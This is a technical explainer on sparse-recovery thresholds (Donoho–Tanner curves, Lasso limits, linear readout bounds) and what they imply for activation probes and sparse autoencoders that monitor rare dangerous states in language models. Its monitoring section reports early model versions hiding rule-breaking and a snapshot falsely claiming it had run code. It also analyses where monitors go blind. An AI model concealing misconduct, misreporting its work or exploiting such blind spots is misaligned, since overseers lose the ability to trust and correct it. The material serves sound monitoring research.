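# Sparse-recovery thresholds and the monitoring of rare features in neural networks

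## Features, superposition and the monitoring problem

Activation monitoring means reading a neural network's internal numbers while it runs to detect something about the input or the network's own processing, such as that a user wants help with a break-in or that the model is covering up a mistake. Some of the states that matter most are very rare. A network also uses the same numbers to represent many properties, so a monitor has to pick one property out of a mixture. How well it can do this is partly a question of compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal with few nonzero entries from fewer measurements than the signal has entries.

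### Activations and features

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a vector of d numbers, called the activation, and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are often hard to interpret individually, so researchers look for features, which are properties of the input or of the model's state that the activation encodes, such as "this text is spam". There is no settled definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which set much of the vocabulary, considers three definitions and tentatively leans towards one.

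The usual assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the d-dimensional space of activations. Word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words, supply the best-known illustration: subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", add the one for "woman", and the result is roughly the vector for "queen". If feature i has direction aᵢ and strength zᵢ, the activation x is a weighted sum:

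x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ + e, or in short x = Az + e.

The matrix A, whose columns are the m feature directions, is called the dictionary. The vector z lists the strengths of all m features, and e is noise, meaning whatever the sum leaves out. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) uses this same form and assumes that z is sparse, meaning that only k of its entries are nonzero and k is much smaller than m.

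Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation is the claim that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility is the claim that a fixed linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the activation's d numbers, can approximate each feature's strength. Linear representation can hold even when linear accessibility fails.

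Superposition is the case in which m is larger than d. Language models have a plain need for it. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), they must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and abstract concepts besides, in at most a few thousand dimensions. But a d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a readout aimed at one feature picks up others. For a readout with weights bᵢ,

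bᵢ·x = (bᵢ·aᵢ)zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (bᵢ·aⱼ)zⱼ + bᵢ·e.

The first term is the signal, the last is noise, and the sum in the middle is interference, the part of the reading that comes from other active features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits a linear reading in this way. A feature with strength zero adds nothing to the sum, which is why a small k helps.

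### Three features in two dimensions

A case small enough to compute by hand, whose geometry comes from Shi and colleagues, has m = 3 and d = 2. Call the features "the user wants malware", "the text is about cooking" and "the text is in French". Give them directions of length 1 at 120° to one another:

- malware: a₁ = (1, 0)
- cooking: a₂ = (−½, √3/2)
- French: a₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −½. Elhage and colleagues describe this triangle as the best arrangement for three features that are equally important and equally frequent. In this example, strengths are never negative, there is no noise, and each feature is read by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction.

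| Active features (strength) | Activation | Malware reading | Cooking reading | French reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware (1) | (1, 0) | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Malware (1), cooking (1) | (½, √3/2) | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| Malware (1), cooking (2) | (0, √3) | 0 | 1½ | −1½ |
| All three (1 each) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only the malware feature is active, interference makes the other two readings negative. A decoder that replaces negative readings with zero, an operation called ReLU, then recovers all three features exactly. Three features therefore fit into two dimensions without loss as long as no two of them occur together. If the cooking feature is also active at equal strength, the malware reading falls by half. If cooking is twice as strong as malware, the malware reading falls to zero, and an alarm on that reading would not go off, even though the malware feature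 is as active as before.

Different weights can fix this case. The readout b = (1, 1/√3) still returns 1 for malware alone, and it is at right angles to the cooking direction, so cooking no longer affects it. However, French text now contributes −1 per unit of strength instead of −½. No readout in two dimensions can cancel both cooking and French text and still respond to malware.

A decoder that searches for the combination with the fewest active features can do better than a fixed readout. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount of all three features leaves the activation unchanged. The activation (0, √3) could therefore have come from strengths of (1, 2, 0) or from those strengths with an equal amount added to each, such as (1.1, 2.1, 0.1). The decoder picks (1, 2, 0), which is correct. But when all three features are active at equal strength, the activation is the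 same as when none is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

For given d and m, a decoder's recovery threshold is the largest k at which it still recovers the active features. Here the threshold is 1 for the readout with ReLU and 2 for the search. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so a great many directions can be almost at right angles to each other, and each overlap is small. The sum of many small contributions can still swamp a reading.

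### Probes, sparse autoencoders and monitors

A linear probe is a small classifier for one feature specified in advance. Training uses activations from examples with and without the feature to fit d weights and an offset, so that the weighted sum is high when the feature is present and low when it is absent. The result is a readout bᵢ of the kind above. It need not point along the feature's own direction aᵢ, because the best weights also depend on which other features the probe must not respond to.

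A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, drawn from a list usually much longer than d. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset and sets negative values to zero, which gives a strength for each direction. A second matrix, whose columns are the learned dictionary, turns these strengths back into an approximate activation. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) sets out; some variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. The learned directions have no names, so people inspect what each one responds to after training. The encoder applies the same step to every input, which takes little compute, whereas per-input sparse inference solves a new optimisation problem for each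 activation, like the search in the example above.

An activation monitor combines such a readout with a rule for pooling scores and a threshold for raising an alarm. Pooling is necessary because a probe scores each token, while the decision to block or review usually concerns a whole response or conversation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares several pooling rules, including the mean over all tokens, the maximum, the score of the last token, and the highest average over a sliding window. The maximum suits dangers that appear in only a few words, but it also lets one stray token set off the alarm. Averaging over all tokens can hide a short dangerous passage in a long harmless text.

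The main alternative to monitoring activations is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives cost and delay as reasons to prefer activations, because the model has already computed them and a small probe can score each token in the same pass. Google has added probes to production versions of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

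A model's text may not show the internal state that a monitor needs to detect. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* is motivated by the concern that an AI could produce harmless-looking outputs while its internal reasoning is misaligned. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) considers agent runs that are unsafe even though no single message in them is harmful. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report on the model, describes early versions that broke a rule and then hid the fact. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these episodes, even when the model's outputs and written reasoning did not make clear whether it was aware of what it was doing.

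A second case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. An early snapshot of the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version won "in my runs", although it could not run code in that session. A tool that translates activations into sentences, and is neither a probe nor an SAE, described the model at those tokens as inventing the experiment. In both cases Anthropic examined episodes it already had reason to suspect, so the cases don't show how often activations alone would have led anyone to such episodes.

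### Two meanings of "rare"

Hidden misbehaviour of this sort is rare, which is different from the sparsity of the features in an activation. Sparsity means that few of the m features are active on any one input. A feature's base rate is the share of inputs on which it is active, and a rare feature is one with a low base rate.

Suppose a layer stores m = 10,000 features and k = 50 of them are active on each token. The average feature then has a base rate of 50/10,000, or 0.5%, and is active 5,000 times in a million tokens. Suppose one of these features represents "the model is concealing something" and has a base rate of one in a million, so it is active about once in the same million tokens. On that token, 49 other features are also active, and they interfere with its reading as much as they would with a common feature's.

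If k were 5 instead of 50, the concealment feature would be active alongside only four others and would be easier to read, but it would still appear only once in a million tokens. Finding 100 natural examples to train a probe would require searching about 100 million tokens, and an alarm triggered by one harmless token in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real case.

The literature makes it easy to confuse a feature's base rate with the number of features active at once. In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues use "sparsity" for the probability that a feature is zero, and they mostly give every feature the same probability. Lowering the base rate of all features together therefore also lowers the number active at once. But a single feature can be much rarer than the rest with little effect on that number. A base rate of one in a million is plausible. Anthropic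 reported that its automated monitoring found clear cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million transcripts of Claude Code, its programming agent. That rate includes only the cases the monitoring caught, and Anthropic warned that it could be higher in other settings.

### How to score a monitor

The detection rate is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that do. Raising the alarm threshold can lower both rates but never increase them, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding FPR. Researchers therefore often fix the FPR first, for instance at 1%, and report the detection rate at that FPR.

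Another common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC can be misleading because it doesn't take the alarm threshold into account. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 harmless cases score higher than every dangerous case, and the other 980 score lower than every dangerous case. The AUROC is 0.98. But a threshold that flags at most 1% of the harmless cases, or 10, must be higher than every dangerous case's score, so the detection rate is zero.

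Detection and false-positive rates also depend on the unit being counted. Alfano and colleagues score every token, set their threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation traces (a trace is the full record of an agent's session), and count detections by chunk, a stretch of the trace that holds one request or action. If an alarm sounds whenever any token crosses the threshold, and errors on different tokens are independent, a per-token FPR of one in 10,000 would trigger the alarm on about 63% of harmless traces of 10,000 tokens. Errors on neighbouring tokens tend to cluster, which lowers that figure, but the per-token and per-trace rates are still different quantities.

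### What has to hold for a monitor to work

A monitor for a rare dangerous state rests on a chain of four conditions.

1. **The model represents the state.** Its activations must differ, in some usable way, between inputs where the state is present and inputs where it is absent. A network with limited room may give none to a feature that it seldom needs, and then no monitor on that layer can find it.

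2. **The decoder can separate the state from other features.** This is a question about the best possible readout of a given kind, before anyone tries to find it. In the two-dimensional example the activation for malware at strength 1 and cooking at strength 2 holds enough information to identify both, but the readout along the malware direction returns zero. A different decoder could succeed there; more training examples for the same type of decoder help only if that type contains a readout that works.

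3. **Training has found the direction.** Compressed sensing takes the dictionary as given, an assumption that *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls unrealistic for neural networks, where one has to estimate it from activations. An SAE must learn the feature's direction from unlabelled data in which it hardly ever appears. A probe needs only a readout for the one feature, but it needs labelled examples. Both can fail for want of data even when a good readout exists.

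4. **The alarm threshold is sound.** Its FPR has to be low enough for the number of harmless cases that will pass through, and the harmless cases used to set it have to resemble those in real use. A probe can rank cases well and still fail here, because the false alarms come from the few highest-scoring harmless inputs.

In their survey, Shi and colleagues grade claims about features in a similar order, from representation to accessibility to identification of the feature directions, and they warn against assuming that one grade logically implies another. A feature can be readable while its true direction remains unknown. That is often good enough for a monitor, which needs a reliable score but not the network's own dictionary.

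## The sharp threshold in recovering a sparse signal

A monitor needs a decoder that can separate the dangerous state from whatever else is active. Compressed sensing describes precisely when this is possible in an idealised case, where the decoder has the exact dictionary A and there is no noise, so that x = Az. The decoder must solve d equations, one for each number in x, to find the m unknown strengths in z. When m is larger than d, infinitely many vectors z satisfy these equations. Recovery is possible only because few entries of the true z are nonzero.

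### Minimising the l1 norm

The obvious method is to look for the solution with the fewest active features. Donoho and Tanner (2005) point out in *Counting Faces of Randomly-Projected Polytopes When the Projection Radically Lowers Dimension* that, with random directions, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to make a vector with k active features the only solution with k or fewer. A layer with d = 4,096 would then allow k = 2,047. But finding that solution generally requires searching through the possible sets of k features. For m = 1,000,000 and k = 370, the number of such sets has more than 1,400 digits.

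The standard workaround is to minimise the l1 norm, |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|, over all z with Az = x. This problem is a linear program, which ordinary software solves efficiently.

The three-feature example shows why a small l1 norm tends to go with few active features. When only the malware feature is active, adding the same amount t to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged, so the candidates are (1 + t, t, t). Minimising the sum of squares gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), because squaring penalises one large strength more than several small ones. The l1 norm counts every unit of strength equally. Lowering the malware strength by 1/3 reduces the norm by 1/3, but it also moves the other two strengths from 0 to −1/3, which adds 2/3. The l1 minimum therefore stays at (1, 0, 0).

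The same accounting works in general. Let h be any nonzero change to z that leaves the activation as it was, so that Ah = 0. A small step in the direction h changes the l1 norm in proportion to

Σ (over active features) sign(zᵢ)hᵢ + Σ (over inactive features) |hᵢ|.

Only the first sum can be negative. Minimisation recovers z if and only if the total is positive for every such h. If k is small, the second sum has far more terms and usually outweighs the first. The condition depends on which features are active and on their signs, but not on the size of their strengths, so without noise a faint feature is as recoverable as a strong one.

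The result also depends on whether strengths can be negative. For the activation with malware at strength 1 and cooking at strength 2, the candidates are (1 + t, 2 + t, t). If negative strengths are allowed, the candidate with the smallest norm is (0, 1, −1), which has a norm of 2 instead of 3 and omits the malware feature. If strengths must be non-negative, it is (1, 2, 0), the correct answer. The non-negative version is the natural comparison for SAEs, whose strengths are never negative.

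### The Donoho–Tanner curve

In large problems, whether l1 minimisation recovers a sparse vector depends on two ratios: d/m, the number of dimensions per stored feature, and k/d, the number of active features per dimension. Suppose the entries of A are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, and m grows while both ratios stay fixed. *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (Donoho and Tanner, 2009) states the theorem that each d/m then has a critical value of k/d. The share of sparse vectors that l1 minimisation recovers tends to 1 below this value and to 0 above it. These critical values form the Donoho–Tanner curve.

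Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari (2015), in *Universality in Polytope Phase Transitions and Message Passing Algorithms*, give the curve explicitly for strengths of either sign. Each positive number α yields one point on it:

d/m = 2φ(α) / (α + 2[φ(α) − αΦ(−α)])

k/d = 1 − αΦ(−α)/φ(α)

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−α) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −α. At d/m = 1/2 the critical k/d is about 0.385, so a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 stored features could have about 384 active at once. If feature strengths are non-negative, the number rises to about 558.

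### Why success stops so abruptly

The proof turns recovery into a question about counting the faces of a solid. The vectors z with an l1 norm of at most 1 form a solid called the cross-polytope, which is an octahedron when m = 3. It has 2m corners, two for each feature, at strengths 1 and −1. A vector with k active features and norm 1 lies on the face that joins the k matching corners.

Multiplying by A projects this solid into d dimensions, where its corners land on the feature directions aᵢ and their opposites −aᵢ. The projected solid contains exactly the activations that some vector of norm 1 or less can produce. If a face is still on the surface after the projection, no vector with a smaller norm produces the activations on it, and l1 minimisation returns the right answer. If the face lies in the interior, a vector with a smaller norm exists, and l1 minimisation returns that one instead.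 The share of patterns (a set of k active features, with signs) that the method recovers is therefore the number of faces still on the surface divided by the original number.

The octahedron in the three-feature example has 12 edges, and its projection into the plane is a hexagon with 6. Each edge represents a pair of active features with particular signs, so the method recovers half of these patterns. The hexagon's edges join features of opposite sign, such as malware and minus French. The line from malware to cooking runs through the interior of the hexagon, so the decoder got (1, 2, 0) wrong when it allowed negative strengths.

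If strengths cannot be negative, the shape no longer has the corners −aᵢ. It becomes a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, and its projection is the solid spanned by the aᵢ alone. In the example, this projection is a triangle with all three edges intact. A solid spanned by fewer points has less interior where a projected face could end up, so non-negative features have the higher threshold.

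The threshold is sharp because the share of lost faces depends exponentially on m. An exact formula gives the expected number of faces that a random projection destroys. It is a sum of terms, each the product of a number of faces and two angles. The number of faces grows exponentially with m, while the angles shrink exponentially, so the share of lost faces behaves roughly like e^(mψ), where ψ depends only on d/m and k/d. As long as ψ is negative, a large m makes the loss negligible. The curve marks where ψ reaches zero, and when m is in the thousands, a small increase in k is enough to cross from one regime to the other.

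Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) proved in *Living on the Edge* that a jump of this kind occurs for any convex function, not just the l1 norm, minimised subject to Az = x with a Gaussian A. The jump's location depends on the size of the cone of changes to z that do not increase the function. They measure this size by the statistical dimension, and recovery becomes likely once d exceeds it. Their simplest bound on the width of the transition is proportional to the square root of m. For m = 1,000,000, guaranteeing 99% success with this bound requires a margin of about 6,900 dimensions, which is useless when d is 4,096. A sharper bound, which Oymak and Tropp (2015) restate in *Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction, with applications*, makes the margin a constant times the square root of the statistical dimension. That square root is about 64 when the statistical dimension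 is near 4,096.

### Most sets and all sets

The curve describes recovery for most sets of active features. Just below it, the method may still fail on a vanishing share of sets. Guaranteeing success on every set requires a much smaller k. At d/m = 1/2, the critical k/d falls from 0.385 to 0.089 for features of either sign, and from 0.558 to 0.134 for non-negative ones.

Language models probably store many more features than two per dimension, and for small d/m Donoho and Tanner derived a simple approximation in their 2005 paper. The threshold for most sets is

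k* = d / (2 ln(m/d)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. They also proved that the formula stays valid when m grows much faster than d, provided that ln m remains small compared with d. For d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, m/d is about 244, ln(m/d) is about 5.50, and k* is about 372. The exact curve gives 373.

| Number of active features allowed | d = 1,000, m = 2,000 | d = 4,096, m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
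| Most sets, either sign | 384 | 373 |
| Most sets, non-negative | 558 | 421 |
| All sets, either sign | 89 | at most about 153 |
| All sets, non-negative | 133 | at most about 178 |

Multiplying the number of stored features by 500 worsens the threshold surprisingly little here, because the threshold depends on m only logarithmically. The advantage of non-negative features shrinks from 45% to 13% and disappears in the limit of small d/m. The entries for all sets in the last column are upper limits, because the approximation used to compute them approaches the true threshold from above.

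These formulas do not depend on a feature's base rate, so a rare feature is as easy to recover as a common one when the dictionary is known.

Donoho and Tanner argued in 2005 that the threshold for most sets is the one that matters in practice, because experiments with randomly chosen sets never run into the few bad ones. That is a good argument when the active set is random, but a dangerous state might occur with much the same other features each time, such as those for code, networks and urgency. If that combination is one of the bad ones, the decoder misses the state every time, even though it succeeds on nearly all other combinations. The guarantee for all sets rules this out, even when an opponent who knows A picks the active features and their strengths.

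One well-known way to get guarantees for all sets is to show that A has the restricted isometry property, which means that A roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. The property also limits the error that noise causes, but *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2010) notes that researchers could establish it only for values of k that were small compared with the Donoho–Tanner threshold.

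### Dictionaries that are not Gaussian

Trained networks don't draw their feature directions from a Gaussian distribution, so it matters how much the curve depends on that assumption. Donoho and Tanner tested this in 2009 with eight other families of random matrices. In some, each entry was drawn independently from two or three values. Others consisted of randomly chosen rows of a fixed Fourier or Hadamard matrix, or of sparse binary columns. They tested each family with non-negative strengths and with strengths of either sign, which made 16 problem suites, mostly at m = 200, 400 and 1,600. The experiment took 2,948,000 optimisations. At each combination of d, m and k, they compared the success rate over 200 problems from the family with the rate over 1,000 Gaussian problems. A recovery counted as a success if it was correct to six digits.

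All the families appear to follow the Gaussian curve when plotted. Most individual comparisons showed no more difference than chance would produce, but the differences drifted systematically with d/m, so the statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that success rates are identical at finite sizes. The drift shrank roughly as 1/√m, and the tests did not reject the weaker hypothesis that all the families agree in the limit of large m. The largest departures, at m = 200, came from matrices consisting mostly of zeros, which often contain linearly dependent columns when they are small.

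The transition also narrowed relative to the threshold, in proportion to 1/√m. In their measurements for Gaussian matrices at d/m = 0.4, with m = 200 and d = 80, success falls from 90% to 10% over a range of about 9 active features, around a threshold of 27. With m = 1,600 and d = 640, it does so over a range of about 26, around a threshold of 216. The range therefore shrinks from about 35% of the threshold to 12%.

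This evidence is more limited at the values of d/m that language models are likely to have. At m = 1,600 the experiment covered values of d/m from 0.1 to 0.9, whereas the example with a million features has d/m = 0.004. The 2005 paper tested that region in 44,000 runs with Gaussian matrices at m = 10,000, and the results followed the predicted curve. But d was at most 100 in those runs, so the threshold was at most 11 active features.

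Bayati and colleagues later gave the first proof, for matrices with independent entries whose distribution has thin tails and includes a small Gaussian component. Oymak and Tropp did not need the Gaussian component and allowed matrices in which most entries are zero, but they required each entry's distribution to be symmetric around zero. Their theorem determines the critical d up to an error that is small compared with m. In the example, d is only 0.4% of m, so that error could be as large as the threshold. Donoho and Tanner also have a proof for non-negative signals that covers a broad class of generic matrices, according to *Spectral Universality of Regularized Linear Regression with Nearly Deterministic Sensing Matrices* (2022). *On the Universality of Noiseless Linear Estimation* (2019) extends the idea from l1 minimisation to the error of the statistically optimal decoder.

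### Noise near the threshold

A real activation includes a noise term e, which rules out exact recovery. The usual decoder, which statisticians call the Lasso, then minimises

½‖x − Az‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|),

where λ sets how much fit to give up for a smaller l1 norm. Donoho and colleagues asked how large its mean squared error per feature can become relative to the noise variance σ², for the worst sparse signal and the best λ. Below the Donoho–Tanner curve their answer is

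worst-case error / σ² = M / (1 − M·m/d).

M is the error in an easier problem, in which the decoder receives each feature's strength separately, with noise of variance 1. It uses soft thresholding, which moves each reading towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any reading smaller than that amount to zero. M grows with k/m.

The denominator accounts for interference, since an error in one feature's strength adds noise to the readings of the others. If the error per feature is E, the effective noise variance is σ² + (m/d)E. Thresholding then gives an error of E = M(σ² + (m/d)E), and solving for E gives the formula. Once M reaches d/m, each round of errors produces at least as much new error, and the worst-case error is unbounded. M reaches d/m at exactly the values of k on the noiseless curve.

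Noise therefore doesn't move the threshold, but it makes recovery much less accurate just below it. For d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, the factor 1/(1 − M·m/d) is about 2.2 at half the critical k, about 12 at 90% of it, and more than 100 at 99%. A decoder can thus be unreliable even when k seems comfortably below the threshold. The 2010 derivation was not fully rigorous, but simulations supported it. Amelunxen and colleagues later completed a proof that the noiseless threshold occurs where the soft-thresholding error M equals d/m.

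Other decoders also have thresholds. Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari (2013), in *Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, studied an iterative decoder that denoises its estimate in each round. They found that it succeeds when d/m exceeds the denoiser's worst-case error. With soft thresholding as the denoiser, this condition reproduces the l1 curve, and a better denoiser allows more active features. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) establishes that even the best possible decoder has a threshold, which depends only on the statistics of the signal.

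Noise also makes it harder to justify treating every dictionary as Gaussian. *Universality of Linearized Message Passing for Phase Retrieval with Structured Sensing Matrices* (2020) points out that matrices made from rows of a fixed orthogonal matrix match Gaussian ones in the noiseless problem, but with noise they behave like rows of a random orthogonal matrix.

### Finding which features are active

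A small average error is not enough for a monitor, because an estimate can be accurate overall and still omit a faint feature. Leaving out a feature of strength 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the total squared error. Identifying exactly which features are active is harder, and with noise it depends on how strong they are, unlike in the noiseless case.

Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, derived limits that apply to every decoder, however much computation it uses. His model has Gaussian matrix entries and noise, both of variance 1. If β is the smallest absolute value among the active coefficients, reliable identification is impossible when

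d < C ln(m/k) / β²,

where C is a constant that he does not specify. Halving the weakest coefficient therefore quadruples this minimum number of dimensions. In Wainwright's model the feature directions get longer as d grows. Rescaled to directions of length 1, as in the three-feature example, the condition says that the weakest strength has to exceed the noise level σ by a factor proportional to √ln(m/k). A simple comparison explains the logarithm. Among a million inactive features, the largest reading due to noise alone is typically about five times σ, and an active feature well below that level is hard to tell from the luckiest of the inactive ones.

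Jin, Kim and Rao (2010), in *Support Recovery of Sparse Signals*, found the exact constant for the case in which k stays fixed while m grows. The required d is ln m divided by a quantity c, which depends on all the active coefficients. To find c, one computes

ln(1 + sum of squared coefficients × signal-to-noise ratio) / (2 × number of features in the group)

for every group of active features and takes the smallest result. Suppose that m = 1,000,000, two features are active, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 1. If both coefficients are 1, the formula gives d of about 50. If one of them is 0.1, it gives about 2,780. The stronger feature is no harder to find than before, and the whole increase is due to the faint one.

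The Lasso pays a further price for getting the set exactly right. Wainwright, in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, located its threshold for Gaussian matrices at

d = 2k ln(m − k) + k + 1.

For d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, this allows about 143 active features, compared with 373 for exact recovery without noise. Making the active features stronger helps only up to a point, because the Lasso fails above this k even if the weakest coefficient stays well away from zero. Wainwright found that when k is very small compared with m and the weakest coefficient shrinks like one over the square root of k, the Lasso comes within a constant factor of the best possible decoder, so more computation would not raise the limit much in that case.

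Monitoring a single state is easier than the task any of these results assume, because the monitor can be wrong about the other 999,999 features. Detection still depends on how strongly the model represents the state, so a faintly represented dangerous state may be undetectable at a value of k where strong features are easy to read.

### What the theorem assumes

The figure of 373 depends on three assumptions about the dictionary and the decoder. The first is that the decoder uses the exact dictionary. If it uses an estimate, an error in aᵢ adds noise that grows with the strength of feature i.

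The theorem also assumes that the directions look random and have no special relation to the set of active features. Donoho and Tanner mention a trivial counterexample, a matrix in which every entry is 1, so all features share one direction and no decoder can tell them apart. A less extreme case could arise in a language model if "the user wants malware" and "the text discusses malware" had nearly parallel directions and were often active together. Structure can also help, since some specially designed matrices succeed notably more often than random ones for non-negative signals. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether the directions in real networks are close enough to random for the curve to apply.

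Finally, the decoder must solve a new optimisation problem for each activation, which with m = 1,000,000 means finding a million unknowns for every token. Linear probes and SAEs do not do this, so k below 373 does not by itself mean that either can read the feature.

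## What a linear readout loses

Linear probes and SAE encoders multiply the activation by fixed weights once, so they can miss features that l1 minimisation would recover. Shi and colleagues illustrate the loss with two features in one dimension. When active, feature 1 raises the activation x by 1 and feature 2 lowers it by 1, so x = z₁ − z₂. Each is active with probability p, independently of the other.

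A ReLU decoder takes the positive part of x as feature 1 and the negative part as feature 2. It errs only when both features are active and cancel out, which happens with probability p², so the errors become negligible as p falls. The best linear readout of feature 1 explains half of that feature's variance, however small p is, because half the variance of x comes from feature 2. A poor linear fit therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing from the activation.

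### Reading every feature on every input

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions linear accessibility requires when the dictionary and the readouts are as well designed as possible. For some tolerance ε, the readouts must satisfy

|bᵢ·Az − zᵢ| < ε

for every feature i and every z that has at most k nonzero entries, all between −1 and 1. The same readouts have to work for all inputs. Up to constant factors, the results are:

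- With l1 minimisation, d of order k log(m/k) is enough for exact recovery.
- With linear readouts, d of order k² log m is enough.
- With linear readouts, d of at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

In all three cases, the required d depends on the number of stored features only through its logarithm, so even linear readouts can handle a number of features that grows exponentially with d. The required d grows much faster with k, the number of features active at once. Doubling k roughly doubles the required d for l1 minimisation but nearly quadruples it for linear readouts.

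The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. Each entry of A is 1/√d or −1/√d, chosen at random, and each feature is read along its own direction. Every direction then has length 1, and the dot product of two directions is an average of d random signs. This dot product exceeds μ in absolute value with probability at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so the probability that some pair exceeds μ is at most m² exp(−dμ²/2). If d is greater than 4 ln m/μ², this probability is below 1, so there must be a dictionary with all overlaps below μ, whose columns are called incoherent. With k features active, the interference in any reading is then less than kμ. Choosing μ = ε/k keeps the interference within the tolerance ε and gives d = 4k² ln m/ε².

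The proof that no design can do much better starts from the m × m matrix of the numbers bᵢ·aⱼ, which measure how strongly readout i responds to feature j. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the other entries are the interference. The matrix is the product of an m × d matrix and a d × m matrix, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d. Noga Alon proved that an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries smaller than η has rank at least of order log n / (η² log(1/η)). Very small interference therefore requires a large d.

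Alon's theorem, applied to the whole table, yields only one pair of features that interfere by more than ε/k, which does no harm. Garg and colleagues therefore apply it to every group of r = m/(4k + 1) features. If d is too small, each group contains such a pair. If a line joins every interfering pair, Turán's theorem then implies that there are at least m²/(2r) − m/2 lines. Some readout must therefore respond by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features, and at least k of these responses have the same sign. An input that activates exactly those k features at full strength shifts the reading by more than ε, although the readout's own feature is inactive. This violates the requirement, so d cannot be that small.

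Overlap between feature directions does not by itself make readings inaccurate, so the argument has to cover directions and readouts together. Garg and colleagues construct a dictionary in which all feature directions are nearly parallel and all readouts are nearly parallel, yet every reading is accurate because each readout is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. This construction needs vectors much longer than 1. If all directions and readouts have length 1 and the tolerance is small, the feature directions must be nearly perpendicular to one another.

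### Adding a threshold

A monitor only has to detect whether a feature is active, but with a linear readout this still requires on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, even though it seems easier than estimating the feature's strength. Garg and colleagues study this case using features that are either on or off, where each readout must exceed a threshold exactly when its feature is on. In the one-dimensional example, the rule x > ½ detects feature 1 correctly unless both features are active.

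Adding an offset and applying an increasing activation function doesn't help either. Such a function never reverses the order of two readings, so if its output separates active from inactive cases, a threshold on the original weighted sum does too. The result covers a linear probe with an alarm threshold and the encoder of a basic SAE. It does not formally cover SAEs that keep only the k largest readings, because whether they keep a reading depends on the others.

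### A hundred active features among a million

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) evaluate the two formulas for m = 1,000,000 and k = 100. They get about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, and note that a typical transformer width of 4,096 lies in between. Both figures set the unknown constant in the formula to 1, so they show how the requirements scale but are not thresholds. According to the Donoho–Tanner curve, l1 minimisation needs about 1,300 dimensions and would almost always fail with 920.

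Another problem with the figure of 20,000 is that the lower bound for estimating strengths holds only if ε is greater than k^(3/2)√5/√m, which is about 2.2 here. Reading every feature as zero is never off by more than 1, so a useful tolerance would have to be below 1, where the theorem does not apply. Garg and colleagues consider the restriction minor because they are mainly interested in k of order log m, which is about 14 when m is a million.

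A simpler bound does cover the example. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, consider readouts that all return 1 for their own feature at strength 1. The mean squared response to other features is then at least

(m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

For d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, the square root of this is 0.0156, so at least one readout has a root-mean-square response of 0.0156 or more to the other features. In the most favourable case, all its responses have the same size and sign, since any other pattern lets a few features shift the reading further. Even then, 65 other active features shift the reading by slightly more than the 1 that the readout's own feature contributes. Linear readouts with thresholds therefore cannot read all million features correctly on every input with more than 65 active features. By the same calculation, k = 100 requires at least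 9,700 dimensions.

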